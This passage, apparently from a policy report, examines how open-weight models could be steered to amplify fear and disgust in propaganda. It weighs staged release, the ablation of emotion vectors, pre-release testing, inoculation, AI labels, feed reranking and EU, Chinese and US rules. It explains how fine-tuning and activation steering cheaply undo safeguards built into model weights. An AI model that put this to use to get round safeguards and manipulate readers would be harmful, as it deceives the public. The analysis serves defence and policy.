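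Making safeguards withstand more training steps may not help much. Casper and colleagues point out that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. An attacker might struggle to find the right training data for dangerous biology, but frightening text is easy to find. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues for more investment in these safeguards but describes them as early-stage. It adds that even heavily protected closed models remain vulnerable to jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's refusals.

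Nearly all the tests use fine-tuning as the attack. Casper et al. and Tse et al. both say that evaluations should cover steering too. This matters more for propaganda than in most areas, because a safeguard could pass every fine-tuning test and still do nothing to stop someone from steering the model with a fear vector.

### Releasing in stages, or not at all

A release can't be undone, so a developer can proceed slowly. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages, citing the risk of misuse. It first let vetted security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings, then gave wider access through its own servers, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Tse and colleagues recommend this approach for models of intermediate risk. They would release low-risk models fully and suspend the release of any that cross their "red lines", which include large-scale persuasion and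 manipulation.

Staged release only delays full access. After the last stage, the developer has no more control than if it had published everything on the first day, so the value of staging depends on what people do during the delay. If a model finds software flaws, defenders can use that time to fix them, but there is no equivalent fix to protect readers from persuasion. The nearest thing is probably detection, since detectors do much better on models whose output they have trained on, and a few months' access would let platforms collect that output in advance.

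Instead of releasing a model in full, a developer could publish most of it and keep a few layers on its own server, but attackers can often reconstruct a small hidden part, and sending data between the two parts slows down every word. The developer could also publish the model in encrypted form, though Casper and colleagues say this is practical only for models with tens of millions of parameters. The model that Diallo and colleagues steered is on the order of a hundred times larger.

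### Can a model lose fear and still understand it?

A model can do almost everything people want from it without any information about making pathogens, but it would be much less useful if it could not handle fear or disgust. It would write dull thrillers and weak safety warnings, and it might miss how frightened someone was when they wrote to a counselling service. It might also fail as a moderator, because recognising a post that compares people to vermin requires some understanding of why vermin disgust people.

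Models appear to use the same emotion vectors for reading and writing. Sofroniew and colleagues gave Claude a message from someone whose phone was almost dead while a stranger was trying to break into their flat. The message named no emotion, but the activations matched the "afraid" vector. In the stories used to make them, the vectors were most active where the text expressed an emotion or a reader would have to infer one. Weakening a vector to limit the emotion in a model's writing could therefore also make the model worse at understanding emotion in what it reads.

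The simplest way to weaken a direction is to subtract the part of the activations that lies along it:

$$a' = a - \beta\,\frac{a\cdot v}{v\cdot v}\,v$$

Here *a* stands for the activations, *v* is the emotion vector and β is the share to remove, from 0 to 1. In the earlier two-number example, the fear vector was (3, −2), the average fear comment was (4, 1) and the contrast categories averaged (1, 3). With β = 1, both averages become (1.69, 2.54). The model can then no longer use this direction to make its writing more fearful or to tell a frightened comment from an ordinary one.

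In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) measured this side effect in two small Qwen2.5 models (0.5 billion and 3 billion parameters). They removed the directions for eight emotions, including fear and disgust, together at one layer and had the models judge whether texts were positive or negative.

| Texts | Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
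| Tweets | 0.5 billion | 87.2% | 77.8% |
| Tweets | 3 billion | 87.5% | 77.8% |
| Film reviews | 0.5 billion | 89.5% | 88.0% |
| Film reviews | 3 billion | 91.0% | 86.8% |

Removing the same number of random directions lowered accuracy on the tweets by less than one point. But this also changed the activations much less, so the researchers repeated the test with changes of equal size. To match the random removal, they removed only part of the emotion directions, roughly 40% in the smaller model and 20% in the larger one, judging by the sizes they report. Accuracy on tweets then fell by 3.2 and 1.6 points, 2.4 and 1.1 points more than with random directions. On a different set of film reviews, the extra loss was about half a point and could have been due to chance.

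So mild weakening reduces accuracy slightly and full removal reduces it more, at least for tweets. The experiment probably overstates the loss from removing fear and disgust alone, since it also removed joy, love and gratitude. On the other hand, telling a good review from a bad one is easier than recognising that a caller is in danger. Khan and colleagues also didn't have the weakened models write anything, so we can't tell whether the weakening would have reduced the amount of frightening text.

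Two other experiments each removed a single direction that runs from unpleasant to pleasant, with very different results. In *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026), this cut accuracy on film reviews by 37.2 percentage points in an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. In *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* (2026), which used a four-billion-parameter version, it barely changed the score, from 0.909 to 0.907, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models and measures differ, but the gap is probably mainly due to when each study trained the classifier that read the activations. The first trained it before removing the direction, while the second retrained it afterwards, and the retrained classifier found the same information elsewhere in the activations.

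A developer who removed a direction and then trained the model a little more could probably restore most of its comprehension. But if the information survives elsewhere in the activations, an operator could probably recover the emotion too, which would weaken the safeguard.

A narrower intervention might do less damage. *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025) found that switching off only two to four neurons in each layer sharply reduced the activations linked to an emotion, and that switching off more, up to 128, added little. This suggests that a safeguard could target only a few neurons, although the study measured activations, not how well the model understood anything. However, in the two models mapped in Choi and Weber's *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), sadness, anger and disgust lay close together, and the differences between emotions were spread over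 many dimensions. Weakening disgust might therefore affect sadness too, as turning disgust up did for Diallo and colleagues' readers. *Negative Before Positive* (2026) traced the processing of bad outcomes to a model's early layers, so interfering with it could also affect the later layers, which depend on the early ones.

A company that hosts a model could avoid some of this loss of comprehension by weakening fear only while the model writes, not while it reads. A downloadable model would need the change in its weights, which process the text it reads and the text it writes in the same way. Even a method that spared comprehension would impair ghost stories along with propaganda, because both rely on the model's ability to write fear well.

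### What to measure before a release

If safeguards in the weights are this weak, the release decision matters more, and a developer needs evidence for it. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it before release by fine-tuning it for harmful purposes. No standard test covers emotional amplification, but the studies so far suggest what one should include:

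1. Steer the model towards fear and disgust separately, at several strengths, on harmless subjects, and have people rate the emotion they perceive.
2. Have them rate clarity too, and ignore any setting that makes the text hard to read.
3. Ask for the same emotion with a good prompt, and then combine the prompt with the vector.
4. Measure what readers feel, what they believe afterwards and whether they act on it.
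5. Repeat all of this on the best models that people can already download.

The first two steps belong together because Diallo and colleagues' ratings showed that fear could rise much further than disgust before the text became less clear. A single score for "emotional steering" would hide that difference.

The last step measures uplift over models that are already available. In an invented example, a new model's ordinary text scores 0.9 for fear, and the highest score any method can get from it while the text stays readable is 4.8. If the best available model already reaches 4.7, releasing the new one adds only 0.1. Assessors should also keep one older model as a fixed reference, so that small increases from one release to the next don't add up unnoticed.

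The reader trial is by far the most expensive part, since it would need about 10,000 people to detect an effect as large as the one facts had. A developer could reasonably skip it when the ratings show no uplift over existing models, but should still test persuasion by facts, where a more capable model is more likely to gain. Tse and colleagues also recommend that developers repeat the relevant tests whenever the training data, training method or form of release changes, and that they test modified versions as well as the original.

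### The dispute over openness

Much of the evidence on emotional steering exists because people can download models. Diallo, Banayeeanzade, Wu, Yong and their colleagues needed access to model activations. Khan and colleagues, at a university in Lahore, used a single workstation graphics card.

Defenders use open models too. Jose and colleagues could fine-tune Llama against propaganda because its weights were available. A moderation team can run an open model on its own machines without sending users' private messages to another company, and can adapt it to languages that large developers neglect. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. Supporters of openness also worry that if only a handful of companies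 controlled capable models, they or the governments over them would decide who could use AI to persuade the public and who could check on them.

Critics answer that much of this research doesn't require publishing the weights. A developer could give vetted researchers access to the activations, which would preserve most of the research without giving everyone else the same tools. Critics also point out that the benefits and harms are not equally reversible. They add that defenders gain only if they adapt faster than attackers, as Tse and colleagues acknowledge.

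Vetting has its own drawback, because whoever draws up the list could easily leave off a small team without connections to a large laboratory. Companies' open releases also provide less openness than supporters promise. None of the 16 notable open releases that Mozilla examined came with the full account of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires, so outsiders can't check what a developer filtered out.

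The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* describes high-level agreement between the two sides on judging a release by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond existing alternatives. By that test, the ability to amplify fear and disgust is a poor reason to withhold a model. Prompting already produces frightening text, small models that can write it are permanently available, and the evidence that extra fear persuades people is weak. Cybersecurity or biological risks may well justify withholding the same model. The answer for fear and disgust would change if an assessment found that a new model's emotional text moved readers' opinions much further than text from models already available to download.

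## Warnings, platform changes and rules

Some measures work regardless of which model wrote a text, because they act on readers, platforms or operators. Short training videos help people recognise emotional manipulation, but they have barely changed what people share. Labelling a message as AI-written doesn't make it less persuasive, but telling readers its purpose can halve its effect. European law, at least on paper, covers an anonymous operator abroad who uses a downloaded model, but authorities would have to find the operator to impose a fine.

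### Teaching people to spot emotional manipulation

Psychological inoculation shows people a weak, harmless example of a manipulation technique so that they recognise real uses of it later. *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues, 2022) tested five 90-second animated videos. Each one warned viewers about a technique, explained how it works and gave a joke example. One dealt with language that provokes outrage or other strong emotions.

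In six trials with 6,464 Americans, participants watched one of these videos or one about freezer burn. They then rated ten invented social media posts, each of which either used the technique or was a neutral post of similar content. The researchers measured discernment, meaning how differently people rated the two kinds of post. The table gives the improvement in standard deviations:

| Video | Recognising the technique | Judging trustworthiness | Choosing what to share |
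|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional language | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Emotional language, repeated a year later | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| Scapegoating | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.11 |

The last two figures for scapegoating, the technique closest to propaganda that directs disgust at a group, were not statistically significant. Roozenbeek and colleagues suggest that people were already fairly good at recognising scapegoating, so the video had less room to improve their performance.

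The effect was much smaller outside the laboratory. Roozenbeek and colleagues ran two of the videos as advertisements on YouTube and, within a day, asked some viewers to name the technique in a headline. They compared 11,432 answers from viewers with 11,200 from similar people who had not seen the videos. For the emotional-language video, the difference was 0.05 on Cohen's *h*, a measure of the gap between two proportions, which means at most about 2.5 more people in every hundred gave the right answer. The researchers had decided in advance that an average effect below 0.10 would be too small to matter, and the average for the two videos was 0.09.

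The result was better for alarming headlines. Viewers did slightly better than other people on a headline about a sick pensioner begging for help in hospital (0.09) and one about a "horrific" television show (0.08), but no better on one about a heartwarming airline (0.01). Each view cost about five cents, and every hundred views produced 2.5 extra correct answers, so each additional person who could name the technique a day later cost at least $2.

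The effect of the training fades, though perhaps slowly. The largest experiment in *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) used a short version of the emotional-language video. Discernment improved by 0.30 standard deviations at first and was still 0.23 higher after 29 days. A second video that repeated how to spot the technique raised the later figure to 0.44, while one that only repeated the warning did little. Maertens and colleagues also write that the effects of videos lost significance within two weeks, which is hard to reconcile with their largest experiment.

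People recognise manipulation more easily when a researcher asks about it than when they are scrolling. In *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025) showed the same emotional-language video to people partway through a simulated feed and recorded what they liked, shared and lingered on. In two experiments with real tweets, the video didn't reduce likes or shares of emotional posts. It also didn't reduce sharing when the feed contained invented posts that used several techniques. Sharing fell, by 0.16 standard deviations, only when the feed consisted entirely of the invented posts about emotional language, half of them manipulative and half neutral.

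Real feeds are more distracting than this simulated one, so the video would probably have even less effect there. *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour* tested it as an advertisement shown to X users who had previously shared misinformation. The study detected no meaningful change in what those users posted, but the advertisement reached so few of the intended people that the test could easily have missed an effect.

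### Whether the training makes people distrust everything

Critics argue that inoculation makes people more suspicious in general. In 2023, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed trials of inoculation games and found that players became more likely to call any news item false, but no better at telling true news from false.

Measuring discernment answers the simplest version of this criticism. If a video made people rate every post one point more manipulative, the difference between the two kinds of post would stay the same and discernment wouldn't improve. Discernment did improve in the video trials, so the videos must have done more than raise distrust of every post equally.

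But the neutral posts in those trials also lacked emotional language. Someone who had learnt only that emotional posts are manipulative would have scored very well, but would also distrust a frightened neighbour's flood warning. Roozenbeek and colleagues acknowledge that emotional language is not necessarily manipulative, and they used sentiment-analysis software to check that the two kinds of post differed. A better test would include posts that are frightening for good reason, which people who had learnt to recognise manipulation would still trust.

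### Telling people that AI wrote it

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing about its author. The messages raised support by 9.7 points out of 100 on average. The AI label changed that increase by 0.1 points compared with no label (interval −1.7 to 2.0), although nearly everyone who saw the label believed it.

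The messages relied on evidence and expert opinion, which may persuade people no matter who supplies them. Gallegos and colleagues expect that a label would weaken personal, human-sounding messages more. A frightened post by a supposed parent is one example, so the result may not apply to text with the fear or disgust turned up.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, compared two kinds of disclosure. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults talked with a chatbot that used facts to argue for a policy and had instructions to hide its aim. One group saw no disclosure, another saw the EU's "AI-generated" label before and during the chat, and a third saw the same label and the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its aim.

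| Disclosure | Change in opinion, points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 |
| "AI-generated" label | 13.1 |
| Label, purpose and instructions | 6.3 |

The label probably failed because it told people nothing new, since at least 98% in every group realised they were talking to a chatbot. The fuller disclosure gave people a reason to argue back, and they argued back more. They also judged the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties for the campaign. The researchers can't tell which part of the disclosure mattered most, and people might pay less attention to it after seeing it many times.

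Fukada's 1983 fear-appeal experiment supports this, since only the warning about persuasive intent weakened the message. If that holds for AI-written text, a useful notice on an amplified post would tell readers what its sender wants, while a notice that the post is emotional would probably do little.

Labels seem to affect belief more when they appear on images. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025, *Labeling AI-generated media online*) showed 7,579 Americans posts with misleading AI-generated pictures. In the first of two experiments, an "AI-generated" label lowered belief in the posts' claims by 0.14 standard deviations but did not clearly change whether people intended to share the posts. In the second, a label that also warned that the image could mislead people lowered belief by 0.34 standard deviations.

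Labels can also mislead people about posts that don't carry them. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes earlier research on the "implied truth effect", in which warnings on some items make the others seem more credible. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes a study in which labels on AI-generated images made people more receptive to false claims with human-made images and more sceptical of true claims with labelled images. Altay and Gilardi similarly found in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* that people doubted headlines with an AI label even when they were true or written by a person.

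This is a problem for a labelling rule that only honest people follow. A charity that labelled its chatbot-drafted flood appeal would lose some trust, and unlabelled propaganda might look more credible beside it.

### Changing what the feed shows

A platform can also change how many people see a post. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), Piccardi and colleagues recruited X users to install a browser extension. As they scrolled, the extension checked posts for eight signs of partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes. For a week, it reordered their feeds so that some people saw more posts with these signs and others saw fewer.

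People who saw less of this content became about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, while those who saw more became about two points colder. Seeing more of it also increased anger and sadness. The change in warmth was small, but it came from reordering content on one site for one week, without removing anything or asking people to learn a skill.

A broader change to the feed had less effect. In 2020, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues switched consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months and detected no change in political polarisation. The chronological feed contained more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, which may have offset any benefit. Which posts a platform demotes seems to matter more than whether an algorithm orders the feed.

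Reordering suits amplified text because it doesn't depend on who or what wrote the post. Wrongly demoting a post also does less harm than wrongly deleting it or publicly accusing its author of using AI. But Piccardi and colleagues targeted partisan hostility, so their extension would probably catch a post that called political opponents vermin and miss a frightening post about a swimming pool. Demoting all frightening posts would also slow the spread of flood warnings.

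### The EU's ban on manipulation

To see what the rules would achieve, suppose an anonymous person outside the EU runs a small downloaded model at home, turns up its fear setting, and uses 200 fake accounts to warn residents of a European town about its pool.

The EU's AI Act has prohibited harmful manipulation since February 2025. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* list four conditions, all of which must hold:

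1. Someone markets, puts into service or uses an AI system.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. These techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The pool campaign meets the first condition and perhaps the second. The Commission's examples of manipulative techniques include a system that plays sounds or shows images to make people more anxious, which resembles a fear setting. The posts might qualify even if every fact in them were correct, because the Commission draws on consumer law, under which the way accurate information is presented can mislead people.

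The third condition is harder to meet. The Commission excludes lawful persuasion and minor influence, and requires that people substantially lose the ability to decide for themselves. The fear-appeal experiments suggest that extra fear would probably change few readers' opinions. A prosecutor would struggle to argue that this is a material distortion, although a campaign designed to distort behaviour can be illegal even if it fails.

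The fourth condition probably rules the case out. The main harms the Commission lists are physical, psychological, financial and economic, and it weighs how severe they are, how long they last, how many people they affect and how vulnerable those people are. Staying away from a pool causes no serious harm of these kinds. Posts that drove readers to attack the pool's staff would be different, because the Commission gives incitement to violence against a group as an example of significant harm. Political propaganda often falls between these two cases, because a changed vote is not obviously an injury to the voter, even if many changed votes would harm the public.

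*Prohibited practices*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, notes that these guidelines are not binding and that the EU's Court of Justice has the final word. The Commission recommends reading the bans narrowly because fines can reach €35 million or, for a company, 7% of worldwide turnover if that is higher.

The Act applies even to operators who are abroad or use open-source AI, and the main obstacle to enforcing it is that the authorities have nobody to fine. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act covers suppliers established outside the EU, as well as foreign users of AI systems whose output is used in the EU. The Act exempts many AI systems released under free and open-source licences, but not from this ban or from the transparency duties. Someone who uses AI purely as a private hobby has no duties as a user, though the Commission does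 not count criminal activity as purely personal.

The Act gives researchers more freedom than propagandists. It excludes systems developed and used solely for scientific research, and the Commission gives research on reactions to deceptive stimuli as an example. A laboratory trial of steered text should therefore be lawful. However, the general exclusion for research and development doesn't cover testing a product on the public in real-world conditions.

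### Transparency duties and their delay

Article 50 of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires chatbots to make clear that they are AI. It also requires suppliers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable form. People who publish AI-written text to inform the public on matters of public interest must also disclose that AI wrote it, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

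The EU delayed part of this in July 2026 through amendments known as the Digital Omnibus. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, systems already on the market before August had until 2 December to start marking their output. The other disclosure duties kept their original date, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, so all the duties now apply. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that there is also a voluntary code on how to mark AI content.

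The rules would require the operator in the pool case to disclose that AI wrote the posts, but the operator would ignore them and could also remove the supplier's marks. Even with full compliance, the posts would only carry the kind of label that made no difference to persuasion in the trials by Gallegos and colleagues and by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr.

The EU's rules for political advertising come closer to the disclosure that worked, because they require advertisers to identify political advertisements and name their sponsors. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr propose a similar rule requiring persuasive chatbots to disclose their purpose and instructions. They add that regulators would need to audit these disclosures, since a sponsor could lie.

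Laws that regulate platforms suit the pool case best, because a platform can close 200 coordinated fake accounts without knowing who runs them or which model wrote the posts. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce risks to elections and public debate.

### What developers have promised

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, published in 2025, lists harmful manipulation among four risks that developers of the most powerful models must assess. The others are cyberattacks, weapons that could kill large numbers of people, and loss of control over AI. Akbulut and colleagues point out that both the code and the AI Act define harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes. In their own tests, they also count attempts to manipulate, because a developer can measure a model's behaviour before release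 but can't yet know what harm it will do.

The code's rules on these risks don't reach small models. The AI Act presumes that a model is powerful enough if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, and Meta trained its eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens:

6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 7.2 × 10²³ operations.

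That is about a fourteenth of the threshold, so a model the size of the one Diallo and colleagues steered falls outside this part of the code. In any case, Meta has refused to sign the code.

Leading companies disagree about whether persuasion belongs in their safety frameworks, the documents that commit them to extra precautions when a model becomes dangerously capable:

- **Google DeepMind** added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. It covers models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour substantially in high-stakes situations. The experiments by Akbulut and colleagues provide the detail behind the manipulation results that the company published for Gemini 3 Pro.
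- **OpenAI** included persuasion in its first framework in 2023 but removed it in April 2025. It said it would deal with the risk through rules on how its models behave, restrictions on political campaigning, and investigations of misuse.
- **Anthropic** set thresholds for weapons and automated AI research in its 2025 policy, but none for persuasion. It bans influence operations in its terms of use and closes the accounts it catches.

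OpenAI's approach makes some sense for hosted models, where the company can act against operators it catches. Of these commitments, only a threshold that the company tests before release could still help with downloadable models.

### China and the United States

China has gone further in requiring labels. Since September 2025, AI services there have had to add visible labels and hidden marks to generated content, including text. Platforms must check for the hidden marks and flag posts they suspect are AI-generated. The duty to flag suspected posts doesn't depend on the operator's honesty, so it could in principle affect the pool campaign if it ran on a Chinese platform. But the platform would have to recognise short, unmarked posts as machine-written, which current detectors do badly.

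American rules leave larger gaps. Gallegos and colleagues mention two federal labelling bills from 2023, but neither became law. Wittenberg and colleagues describe California's AI Transparency Act as requiring disclosures for AI-generated images, video and audio, so it wouldn't cover written posts. The Foreign Agents Registration Act requires people who do political work in the United States for foreign governments or other foreign clients to register and label what they distribute. It doesn't cover an operator who stays abroad and works alone.

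### The free-speech objection

Political speakers have always tried to stir people's emotions. A campaigner against a polluting factory may want readers to be afraid of its smoke and disgusted by what it puts in the river, and both feelings may be justified. A law against stirring up excessive fear would require an official to decide how much fear of the factory is justified, and the factory's owners, along with any government that supported them, would have an interest in that decision.

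American courts protect emotional speech for related reasons. In *Cohen v. California* (1971), the Supreme Court overturned a man's conviction for wearing a jacket with an obscenity about the military draft. It held that the Constitution protects the emotional force of words as well as the ideas they express. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), it struck down a law that required people to ask the post office to deliver foreign communist propaganda addressed to them. That case concerned the rights of readers, so the objection still applies when the writer is a foreigner abroad.

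Defenders of regulation can answer that an AI's fear setting differs from a campaigner's own fear, because the setting adds the same amount of fear however serious the danger is. This is a good moral argument but would make a poor law, because investigators would have to judge the emotion in a post without knowing what produced it.

The objection is much weaker against rules about deception. One person who pretends to be 200 residents is lying about how many people are worried, whether the posts are calm or fearful. A platform can act on that lie without judging the opinion or its tone. Such a rule should still allow a dissident to use one false name to stay out of prison, because a single pseudonym doesn't misrepresent how many people hold a view.

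Compulsory disclosure of purpose lies between the two. It informs readers without changing the message, but it makes speakers say something that lowers people's trust in them. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note that governments and other public bodies might want to use chatbots for good causes, such as informing people in a crisis. Following the rule could cut their persuasive effect by about half, putting them at a disadvantage to covert operators who ignored it. The rule would therefore work best on those who can be made to follow it, such as registered campaigns and the companies that host their chatbots.
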